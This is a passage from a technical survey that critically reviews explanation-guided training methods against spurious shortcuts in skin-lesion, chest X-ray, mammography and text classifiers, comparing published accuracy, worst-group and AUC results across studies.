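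The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only three runs, and RRR's cancer accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.3 points across them. But every alternative to ordinary training detected fewer cancers, so the loss is probably real. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect the loss, because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. RRR's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.2%.

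The last column suggests that most methods mainly exchanged fewer false alarms for more missed cancers. A network that has learned to associate a missing patch with cancer gives every lesion without a patch, benign or malignant, a higher cancer score, so it catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Removing the shortcut reduces both. Requiring a higher score before the ordinary network reports cancer would make a similar exchange. For most methods, the average of the two accuracies stayed within about two points of ordinary training, so they did little to help the network tell cancers from benign lesions. PGD-Ex with RRR raised the average by 2.2 points.

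If this explanation is right, part of the ordinary network's 79.6% came from the shortcut, and the penalty may not have damaged the network's ability to recognize cancer. A developer should then choose a new decision threshold after the correction. Lowering it would catch some of the missed cancers but also cause more false alarms.

The comparison with Group DRO is fairer here than on the digits or leaves because these groups separate lesions with and without a patch, although Group DRO still had no cancers with patches to learn from. Its worst-group accuracy was within two points of RRR's, a difference well within the variation between runs.

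### Taking the patch away

Heo and colleagues also ran an intervention test on three of their networks. They replaced each patch with its average colour, so that it looked more like skin, and measured accuracy on the same benign lesions again.

| Training | With the patch | Patch removed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-Ex | 99.0% | 62.2% |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5% | 81.6% |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 99.6% | 82.5% |

All three networks evidently still relied on the patch, despite training meant to make them ignore it. The altered images may also have caused errors for other reasons, and the results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 9.5 to 17 points. PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex had almost the same worst-group accuracy, so that measure did not reveal the 19-point gap between them in this test.

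Heo and colleagues suggest another reason why networks do so well on lesions with patches. These images are consistently at a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even without the patch. Scale would then be a second cue that masking the patch cannot remove.

The reverse test would measure the more dangerous mistake, which is missing a cancer. An auditor could paste patches beside cancers and count how many cancers the network then classifies as benign, much as Adebayo and colleagues added tags to X-rays. This would take little extra work because Rieger and colleagues' masks already outline thousands of patches.

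### Higher scores with R4

Ghitu and colleagues used the same three groups and an even smaller network. Only the benign lesions with a patch, less than half of the images, had masks. The last column below is again calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | Average of three groups | Worst group | Average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 51.7 | 97.2 |
| RRR | 72.5 | 63.0 | 77.3 |
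| IBP-Ex with RRR | 83.3 | 70.9 | 89.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 95.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 85.4 | 71.5 | 92.3 |
| Rand-R4 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 91.8 |

RRR raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy on the other two groups by 20. The main results don't give accuracy on cancers separately, but they set limits on it. If benign lesions without a patch were the worst group under ordinary training, as in Heo and colleagues' runs, the ordinarily trained network recognised at least 94% of cancers. The RRR network recognised at most 92%, and possibly as few as 63%.

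Ghitu and colleagues found a likely cause by calculating how far the input gradient could vary under small changes to the image. RRR reduced this range within the patches from 0.42 to 0.0017, but the range was nearly as small in the rest of the image. They conclude that the RRR network learned poorly from every region, including the lesion.

Rand-R4 did much better. Its worst-group accuracy means that it recognised at least 78% of cancers, though the ordinary network may have recognised more. Rand-R4 was also the best of three variants on this dataset, but it was unreliable on the sugar beet leaves, and a developer would have to choose a variant before seeing the test results.

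The gains are clearer on Ghitu and colleagues' other set of skin images, which has planted patches. Ordinary training reached 50.3% average accuracy, no better than guessing between two classes, while RRR reached 68.4% and Cert-R4 78.2%. The cue is misleading in both classes of these test images, unlike in ISIC, so a changed threshold alone can't explain the higher accuracy here.

### Why the four studies disagree

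The studies share a cue, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Rieger | Friedrich | Heo | Ghitu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG16, pretrained | VGG16 | 4 convolutional layers, 3 others | 3 convolutional layers, 2 others |
| Test images | With and without patches | Without patches | Three groups | Three groups |
| Main measure | AUC and F1 | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
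| Ordinary training | F1 0.56 | 88.4% | 55.9% | 51.7% |
| RRR | F1 0.46 | 88.1% | 60.2% | 63.0% |

Heo and colleagues attribute CDEP's weaker results in their study to the different measure and the lack of pretraining. Both explanations are plausible. A small network trained from scratch has to learn everything about lesions from this dataset, and a plaster is much easier to learn than the features of a lesion. A pretrained network starts with useful visual features, so it may rely less on the plaster, and a penalty may help it less. No study trained both kinds of network and scored them in the same way, so this remains a guess.

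The choice of measure matters at least as much. Reporting accuracy separately for cancers and benign lesions, along with AUC on images without patches, would show whether a method improved the classifier or only moved its threshold.

### Editing a model's rules

*Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* describes a method that lets people correct the concepts a classifier uses, rather than make separate masks for rulers and dark corners. Nobody needs to know the cues in advance, because the method finds candidate concepts by grouping similar patterns in the model's behaviour. It then uses example images to learn a direction in the network's internal activations for each concept.

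The method converts the network's features into scores for these concepts, and a final logic layer turns the scores into a diagnosis. If that layer treats dark corners as evidence of cancer, a person can rewrite the rule once for all images.

Removing a concept from the rules may not remove its influence. If the score for an irregular border also rises when a ruler lies beside the lesion, the ruler can still affect the diagnosis after someone deletes the rule about rulers. An edited model therefore needs the same intervention tests as a model trained with masks. The person making the edit must also recognise which concepts are medically irrelevant.

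### Skin tone

Friedrich and colleagues warn that their images show only Europeans with lighter skin, so their results don't generalise to other skin tones. Rieger and colleagues made their masks with a rule that picks out colours unlike Caucasian skin, so on darker skin it could mark healthy tissue or even the lesion as irrelevant. Masks that covered too much did the most harm in Ghitu and colleagues' tests with damaged masks. Comparing each region with the surrounding skin in the same photograph might work better.

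Even with correct masks, testing whether the classifier works on darker skin requires images of patients with a range of skin tones, preferably from clinics that supplied none of the training images. All four studies tested on images from the ISIC collection, where rulers, dark corners and other unmarked cues may predict the diagnosis as they do in training.

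## Radiology classifiers

The skin-lesion studies could not show how a classifier would perform in another clinic. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested networks on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. The 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling rule there also counted images as pneumonia more readily.

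The table gives AUC, the chance that an image with pneumonia scores higher than one without.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored very well on the pooled test images, but on each hospital's images alone it did no better than the network trained only on that hospital. Many pairs in the pooled set consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH, and a network can rank these correctly by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score. Ranking the images by hospital alone, without using their content, reached an AUC of 0.861.

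Zech and colleagues treat the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 as a failure to generalise. But 0.815 is higher than the same network's AUC at either training hospital, so the pooled score was probably inflated, and the network did not clearly get worse in Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise.)

A second experiment gives better evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, AUC was 0.739 on pooled images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. AUC on the Indiana images was also lower with the three other unbalanced training sets, although the margins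 of error overlap.

### What gives a hospital away

A network trained to identify the hospital was right for at least 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Masking the token would not have removed every clue. When Zech and colleagues divided the network's final feature map into 49 cells, an average of 36 cells could each identify NIH images with at least 95% certainty. Each cell draws on pixels well outside its own area, so this doesn't prove that every part of an X-ray reveals the hospital, but the signal is clearly not confined to one corner.

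A model trained at a single hospital can still rely on spurious cues. Another network classified all 6,254 test X-rays from Mount Sinai correctly as inpatient or emergency, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had inverted colours.

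Some shortcuts come from treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and Zech and colleagues note that drains often appear in the NIH images labelled as collapsed lungs. A network may learn to detect the drain, which is easier to see than the collapse. It could then miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who still need the diagnosis. As with asthma in the pneumonia data of the 1990s, the cue reflects care the patient has already received. Testing at another hospital may not expose this shortcut, because doctors there use drains too. The test set needs to include images of collapsed lungs without drains, scored separately.

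### Burned-in text and attention heads

Hospital software often stamps names or codes into the image itself. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the parts of a network that respond to this text. They cite a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, which found that COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how hospitals acquired their images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi wanted to locate such a shortcut inside a model.

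ViT-Base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs, has 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. In one X-ray with text in the corner, head L8H10 put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch. This head attended to the top left corner more than twice as strongly as to the centre in 123 of 200 X-rays (62%) from a COVID-19 collection, and in 79% of 200 NIH images.

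To test whether the text was responsible, the researchers first covered the corner with uniform grey. Attention to the corner rose, apparently because the grey square stood out. They then inpainted the corner, filling it with texture from its surroundings. In the 123 affected images, the head's attention to the lungs increased by a factor of 1.52 on average. In the other images it hardly changed (a factor of 0.99). This is good evidence that something in the corner, most likely the text, attracts the head's attention.

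The attention head's behavior in ViT-Base is not evidence that any classifier uses the text to diagnose disease, because ViT-Base had never trained on X-rays and the head could not have learned a link between text and illness. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched the head off in a version trained to diagnose chest X-rays, 4.9% of predictions changed for the affected images and 5.2% for the rest. Switching off two more heads as well raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

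The researchers conclude that the network stores the shortcut in many places, where tests of its output cannot find it. The simpler explanation that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text fits equally well. The two extra heads don't help decide between these explanations, because the researchers chose them for their concentrated attention and did not show that they respond to text. Inpainting the corner and measuring the change in the diagnosis would test reliance on the text directly, but the paper reports only the change in attention.

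### Radiologists' marks on mammograms

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz et al., 2021) trained a network to classify the edges of breast masses. Radiologists use these edges to help decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. An edge can be clear, blurred or spiculated. A spiculated edge has fine lines radiating from it, which suggests cancer. The first attempt used ProtoPNet, an existing network that compares an image with stored examples called prototypes. It was accurate on validation images, but some of its prototypes for spiculated edges showed healthy tissue.

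They had 516 usable images from Duke University's hospitals, each with a rectangle around the mass. On 30 of them, a radiologist also traced the parts of the edge that determine its type. Let $S_{nj}$ be a map of how closely each part of image $n$ resembles prototype $j$, and let $A_n$ be 1 wherever the radiologist did not mark the image as relevant. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \sum_n\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{same type}} \lVert A_n \odot S_{nj}\rVert_2 + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other types}} \lVert S_{nj}\rVert_2\Big).$$

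A prototype for spiculated masses may match a spiculated mass only along the marked edge, and should not match a clear-edged mass anywhere. If an image is marked only with a rectangle, everything outside the rectangle counts as irrelevant. Each training step combined 10 images that had detailed marks with 75 others, so the few detailed marks affected every step.

The table shows the AUC for classifying edge type on 78 test images, and the share of the most strongly highlighted pixels that fell inside the mass or on the marked edge.

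| Network | AUC | Inside the mass | On the marked edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 94% | 41% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | 51% | 24% |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 0.947 | 45% | 21% |

The marks clearly changed what the maps highlight. Barnett and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that the marks also improved accuracy. An ordinary VGG-16 did about as well, and IAIA-BL differs from ProtoPNet both in using the marks and in how it pools the maps. When they tuned the penalty on validation images, versions without it were among those with the highest AUC. At predicting cancer, IAIA-BL had an AUC of 0.84, VGG-16 0.87 and Duke's radiologists 0.91, with wide margins of error.

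Barnett and colleagues say that IAIA-BL's explanations are guaranteed to match its reasoning, because it computes its answer from the maps. That is an advantage over a heat map made afterwards, but the maps don't establish which pixels matter. Each position in the network's last layers combines information from a large part of the image, so a match at the edge of a mass can reflect tissue elsewhere. All the images came from Duke, so the study doesn't test whether the marks would help at another hospital.

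### Guided maps for chest X-rays

*Attri-Net*, by Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), also builds its explanation into the prediction. For each disease, one network generates the changes that would make an X-ray look free of that disease. A logistic regression then predicts the disease from this map of changes. Sun and colleagues guide the map with the energy loss described earlier, which decreases as a larger share of the map falls inside a marked region.

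Few chest X-rays have such marks, so the researchers combined all the marked regions for each disease into one large region and used it for every image without marks of its own. This is reasonable for an enlarged heart, which is always in roughly the same place. For two diseases that had no marks in the ChestX-ray8 dataset, they used a square of 300 by 300 pixels, which covers 88% of the image and excludes little more than the border.

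| Dataset | Marks used in training | AUC, unguided → guided | Share of map in diseased region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 187 images | 0.873 → 0.848 | 20.7% → 40.0% |
| ChestX-ray8 | 182, for three of five diseases | 0.779 → 0.774 | 15.8% → 32.7% |
| VinDr-CXR | 75 per disease | 0.789 → 0.773 | 7.5% → 15.6% |
| VinDr-CXR | All training images | 0.789 → 0.782 | 7.5% → 20.4% |

Guidance at least doubled, or nearly doubled, the share in the right region and slightly lowered AUC on all three datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided version had been exploiting irrelevant features. That would explain the lower AUC, but so would a penalty that suppresses useful features. Each model was trained and tested on the same dataset, and only images from elsewhere could distinguish between these explanations.

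They also planted a shortcut by adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert images with an enlarged heart. The share of the text's pixels among the most highlighted tenth of the average map for that disease was 74.7% without guidance and 0.2% with it. But the network that draws the map still receives the text as part of the X-ray, so it could respond to the text by drawing larger changes over the heart, where the guidance allows them. The paper doesn't report how adding or removing the text affects the predictions.

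Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, combined human marks with a rule that needs none. They used ChestX-Det, in which radiologists had outlined the diseased areas, with 3,025 images for training and validation and 553 for testing. Let $M_c$ be the model's attention map for disease $c$ and $R_c$ the region marked for it. The two added losses are

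$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}} = 1 - \frac{2\,|M_c \odot R_c|}{|M_c| + |R_c| + N_{\text{out}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \text{average of } |\cos(M_c, M_d)| \text{ over pairs of diseases.}$$

Here $N_{\text{out}}$ is the number of highlighted pixels outside the marked region. The first loss falls as the map and the region overlap more, and the second falls as the maps for different diseases become less alike.

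| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 88.1 ± 0.3% | 68.2 ± 2.5% |
| Human marks only | 88.4 ± 0.2% | 66.9 ± 1.2% |
| Separation only | 89.3 ± 1.0% | 67.6 ± 1.2% |
| Both | 89.3 ± 0.7% | 69.4 ± 1.9% |

The human annotations did not improve AUC once the maps were separated. F1 was highest when both losses were used, but the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The separation rule can't identify a shortcut, since two maps can differ while both miss the lungs. Shu and colleagues claim better generalisation because the gap between validation and test scores shrank, but both sets come from the same collection, so the smaller gap is not evidence of how the model would perform at a new hospital.

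### Do better maps bring better generalisation?

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) more directly tested the assumption behind this work, that a network generalizes poorly because it relies on the wrong parts of the image. If that is true, making the network rely on the right parts should improve both its saliency maps and its accuracy on new data.

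The experiments used two tasks, each with a known spurious cue. In the first, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sources, NIH and PadChest. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH. The test images reversed this. In the second, networks had to recognise pneumonia, and the cue was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The masks for the heart task were circles that excluded the edges of the image, and those for pneumonia were boxes around the affected areas.

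The researchers compared five ways of using the masks:

- **Masked** trains on images in which the pixels outside the relevant region have been shuffled.
- **ActDiff** shows the network both the full image $x$ and the shuffled version $\tilde{x}$, and penalises $\lVert o(x) - o(\tilde{x})\rVert_2$, the difference between its internal representations of the two.
- **Adversarial** trains a second network to tell these representations apart, and the classifier to prevent it.
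- **GradMask** penalises the input gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the region.
- **RRR** penalises the gradient of the summed log-probabilities there, as before.

The table gives AUC on test images with the reversed cue. It also gives the overlap between the mask and the most influential pixels according to integrated gradients, where 1 is a perfect match. The "no cue" columns are for networks trained and tested on data in which the cue did not predict the disease. All figures are averages over ten runs.

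| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Heart, AUC, no cue | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
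| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Masks often helped when the cue reversed, but the networks that generalised best did not have the best heat maps. In the heart task, Masked had the highest AUC, although its overlap was far below ActDiff's and its maps highlighted the shoulders even more than those of an ordinarily trained network. In the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. Better maps did go with better accuracy on an artificial dataset of crosses with a box in one corner. Developers who validate a method only on planted cues could therefore trust its heat maps too much.

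Viviano and colleagues point out that they used small datasets and extreme shifts. Their evidence against RRR is also weak. They tried penalty strengths only up to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, though the scales may not be comparable between implementations. RRR's overlap stayed the same as in ordinary training. Because the penalty didn't move the attributions, the results can't show what would happen if they moved. In the pneumonia task, every overlap was so low that differences between methods mean little.

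The test gave the masks one unrealistic advantage. The researchers chose settings and decided when to stop training using validation images with the reversed cue, which a hospital wouldn't have if it didn't suspect a cue.

The study is stronger evidence against treating heat maps as proof of a correction than against using masks. Barnett, Sun and Shu and their colleagues do not answer this criticism, because all three groups report better maps without testing at another hospital. In the heart task, ordinary training with the cue gave an AUC 0.23 lower than ordinary training without it (the "no cue" columns), and the best use of masks recovered 0.07 of that difference. Developers who can balance the sources would do much better to do so than to rely on masks.

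### Cues that no mask isolates

As one explanation for their results, Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to detect a pattern inside the permitted region and then respond to similar patterns outside it. The masks also don't keep the network from relying on spurious cues inside the region.

A chest drain is a spurious cue that overlaps the lung on the X-ray, so a model can still use it when annotators mark the lungs as relevant. An annotator could mark the drain as irrelevant, but would have to trace it in each image, and the mask would also cover the lung tissue behind it.

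Exposure and scanner type are harder still to handle, because they affect every pixel. Suppose a second hospital's scanner makes each pixel brighter by 0.1, and a network's score is the average brightness of pixels in the lungs. The mask is 1 everywhere outside the lungs. The score doesn't depend on those pixels, so its gradient there is zero and the network satisfies every explanation penalty. Replacing the whole background wouldn't change the score either. Yet the same patient would score 0.1 higher at the second hospital. Extending the mask over the lungs would remove the cue, but also everything the network needs for a diagnosis.

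The direction of the X-ray beam has a similar effect. In the pneumonia task, Viviano and colleagues averaged the X-rays of sick and healthy patients separately, and the two averages differed strongly in the shoulders and torso as well as the lungs. Inverted colours, like those in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays, also change the whole image.

Changing the data makes more sense for such cues. Zech and colleagues' network did equally well inside and outside the training hospitals when both had the same rate of pneumonia. Randomly varying brightness or inverting colours during training could also help, but only with differences that someone knows how to imitate. Rieger and colleagues' method of giving single pixels no importance partly worked for coloured digits. It might reduce reliance on overall brightness, but a network can also recognise a scanner by its texture.

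Balancing the data requires a record of where each image came from. Mount Sinai recorded the department for 31,076 of its 31,838 portable X-rays, so a developer could have balanced pneumonia rates between departments without knowing what made their images look different.

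## Text classifiers and language models

Some cues are easier to mark in text than in X-rays, because software can find every occurrence of a word. But gradient penalties are harder to apply to text, because it consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list and can't change slightly, for example to something halfway between "film" and "plot". A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the common version of BERT, a transformer from 2018, each embedding has 768 numbers. Researchers therefore take the gradient with respect to the embedding and combine the 768 values into one score per token.

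A slightly changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. The gradient can therefore be close to zero at every real word even though replacing one word with another reverses the prediction, as with the S-shaped curve for the source tag.

Whether a word matters also depends on the sentence. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) gives two texts containing the word "black" that a BERT classifier labelled as hate speech. One was a newspaper sentence about ethnic violence in Africa, and the other was a post calling black people backward. A separate mask for each text could treat the word differently in each, but someone would have to read every text. Most studies instead use one list of words for the whole dataset.

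Other cues are properties of the whole text. If a model is biased toward long answers, no particular token is responsible, and marking every token as spurious would leave the model no usable input. Tone and formatting pose the same problem, as does a scanner that affects every pixel of an image.

### Identity terms

Comments that mention gay people or Muslims are often attacks on them, so a classifier can learn that the words themselves are toxic. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a small convolutional network on 95,692 Wikipedia comments and penalised the integrated gradients of a list of identity terms. Without the penalty, the network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. With the penalty, it gave both sentences about 14%.

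The effect on real comments was much smaller. The table shows errors as a share of all test comments that contain an identity term.

| Training | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Identity terms replaced by one token | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Penalty on identity terms | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The penalty removed about a quarter of the false alarms with almost no downside, whereas replacing the words made the network miss more toxic comments. On artificial sentences such as "Being [identity] is wonderful", the penalty nearly eliminated differences in error rates between identities. This test is easy because the identity word never affects the correct label. Liu and Avci concede that their classifier also ignores an identity term when someone uses it as an insult.

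The opposite constraint, which pushes the attributions of known toxic words towards 1, helped when the network was trained on only 1% or 5% of the data. With that little data, however, a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than either network.

Kennedy and colleagues wanted BERT to keep using identity terms in hateful contexts. Their penalty hides a word and measures how much the hate score $s$ changes:

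$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \sum_{w \,\in\, x \,\cap\, S} \phi(w)^2, \qquad \phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big].$$

$S$ is the list of identity terms, and the average is over versions of the text in which a language model has rewritten the words near $w$. Suppose a classifier adds 4 to its score only when an identity term appears with a dehumanising phrase. In a post with both, plain occlusion hides the identity term and leaves the surrounding words unchanged, so the score falls by 4 and the penalty is 16. If the phrase appears in only 5% of the rewritten versions, the average change is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.04. Training with the rewritten versions can therefore remove the effect of an identity term on its own while preserving the effect of the combination, whereas plain occlusion penalises both effects.

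They trained on posts from Gab and Stormfront, two websites with a lot of hate speech. They then counted false alarms on New York Times articles containing the same identity terms, assuming that none of the articles was hateful. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Gab, recall | Gab, F1 | Gab, false alarms | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 67.9% | 22.2% | 55.4% | 7.7% |
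| Identity terms deleted | 60.1% | 63.4% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 7.5% |
| Plain occlusion, strength 0.1 | 69.7% | 64.1% | 10.6% | 53.8% | 4.6% |
| Rewritten contexts, strength 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5% | 16.8% | 55.6% | 6.1% |
| Rewritten contexts, strength 1 | 69.4% | 66.7% | 9.9% | 55.0% | 4.6% |

On the Gab data, the stronger penalty more than halved false alarms, about as much as deleting the identity terms did, and the classifier found 69% of the hateful posts, compared with 60% when the terms were deleted. This supports the idea that identity terms carry information in context. On the Stormfront data, however, recall was slightly higher with the terms deleted (57.0%) than with the penalty (54.4%). Plain occlusion reduced false alarms almost as much as the stronger penalty on both datasets, and its F1 was lower by no more than the variation between runs, so the benefit of rewriting the context is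 uncertain.

*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, trains RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, to match the words that annotators highlighted in each post as reasons for its label. The best variants raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.84. False alarms on posts that mention identity groups also fell, though not for every group. The loss gives every unhighlighted word a target of zero, as HINT does for pixels. The preprint does not compare human highlights with random ones, so the highlights may not have caused such a small gain.

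### Two names in film reviews

Ghitu and colleagues adapted Decoy MNIST to text. They took 25,000 film reviews from IMDB and put "spielberg" at the start of every positive one and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In each test review, they inserted one of the two names, chosen at random, at a random position. They fine-tuned BERT and used an automatic method to find the words to mark.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
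|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| RRR | 71.4 ± 2.3% | 64.7 ± 19.7% |
| RRR, averaged over altered texts | 74.0 ± 3.8% | 68.6 ± 25.3% |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2 ± 3.6% | 74.0 ± 5.4% |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8 ± 2.7% | 83.0 ± 12.3% |

Ordinary training failed completely. For comparison, an ordinary BERT model in *UNMASK* reached 92.1% on IMDB reviews without inserted names. RRR recovered half of the lost accuracy and Adv-R4 almost nine tenths, though these estimates are rough because the two teams trained BERT differently. The worst-group figures vary so much between runs that a single RRR run could easily produce a model that still relied on the names.

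Adv-R4, the text version of R4, swaps whole words rather than moving embeddings by small amounts. It takes the marked words one at a time, replacing each with whichever entry in a list of known spurious words makes the gradient largest. It then penalises the gradient on the altered review.

The choice of gradient may explain much of Adv-R4's lead. For text, Ghitu and colleagues differentiate the classification loss, which gives $(1 - p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Suppose a model relies entirely on the inserted name and classifies a positive review containing "spielberg" correctly with $p = 0.99$. The factor is then 0.01, which leaves RRR little gradient to penalise. Replacing "spielberg" with "jonah" lowers $p$ to 0.01 and raises the factor to 0.99. Adv-R4 can find this swap because both names have to be on the list for the masks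 to cover them.

Training on the swapped reviews with their original labels, as CAIPI does with counterexamples, might therefore work as well as the penalty and would be simpler, but the comparison doesn't include it. Deleting both names from every review would also solve this problem, so Decoy IMDB tests whether a penalty works on text but doesn't test whether one is necessary.

### Finding cues in text automatically

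A developer can't write a list of cue words without knowing the cues. *UNMASK* uses a language model to propose surface patterns from 5,000 unlabelled examples. Each pattern is a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The software keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, then tests whether a classifier uses them. GPT-4o edits a text to remove the pattern without changing the text's correct label, a second language model checks the edit, and the software measures how much the classifier's probability changes.

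The main test used MNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The ten selected patterns included known shortcuts, such as treating negation in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction and shared words as a sign of implication. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model used it. A strong correlation in the data is therefore poor evidence that a particular model has learned it, and a word list built from correlations may penalise harmless features.

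In film reviews, the software found words that strongly predicted the sentiment label and could test 13 of them. Removing those words while preserving the sentiment didn't significantly change BERT's predictions. Words like these tend to express the sentiment itself, so they would be bad candidates for a mask.

In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, six of the ten patterns involved identity terms. Together they covered six of the dataset's eight identity groups, although the software never saw the group labels. Last-layer retraining with groups based on the verified patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. A published figure for the same method with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%. Retraining with groups based on the ten words most associated with a label gave only 64.8%, and none of those words named an identity group.

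The ranking reversed with another correction method, which trains the main model alongside a simple model that uses only the suspect patterns, and the word-based groups did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%. *UNMASK*'s patterns made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identity groups and less accurate on toxic ones. As with the skin-lesion classifiers, part of the correction reduced false alarms but increased missed cases, so a moderator would want to see both error rates.

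In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. An edit can change more than the intended pattern, and the software often removes several patterns at once, so the measured change may overstate the effect of any single pattern.

Code can describe some cues that a mask can't, such as length. *UNMASK* also searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers used to test reward models. In the subset on staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. Among the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. The search examined only the data, so it doesn't show that any reward model relies on these patterns, and developers may have intended a preference for refusing dangerous requests.

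### The cost in large models

An input-gradient penalty requires two backward passes, so the software must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass and the first backward pass until the second is finished. In a transformer, these include attention weights for every pair of tokens. A text of 4,000 tokens has 16 million pairs, so a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer would need to store about 16 billion attention weights, or 33 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fast attention software avoids storing the weights by recomputing them in pieces, but much of it was written for a single backward pass, so a developer who adds the penalty may have to store them after all.

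More precise attributions take even more computation. Liu and Avci's network took one minute to train normally and 30 minutes with integrated gradients computed in 50 steps. Using 10 steps reduced this to six minutes. Their network was tiny, and the same slowdown would be prohibitive for a model that takes weeks to train.

It is also less clear which output to differentiate in a language model. RRR differentiates the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000 entries, so nearly all the terms in that sum would be for tokens the model had almost no chance of producing. A long answer also contains many tokens, and a word in the prompt may be irrelevant to one but essential to the next.

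Kennedy and colleagues' penalty uses occlusion, so it needs extra forward passes followed by an ordinary backward pass, but no second derivative. Training on edited texts is even simpler. These two methods look like the more practical ways to use human annotations in a large model.

The text models in these penalty studies have at most a few hundred million parameters, so the studies provide no direct evidence that an explanation penalty would work on a frontier language model. Even a small transformer can satisfy a penalty on top-layer attention while its lower layers still use words that annotators did not mark.

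### Removing internal features

For large models, people can judge features inside the network instead of words in each text. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues proposed doing this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A person can often tell what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

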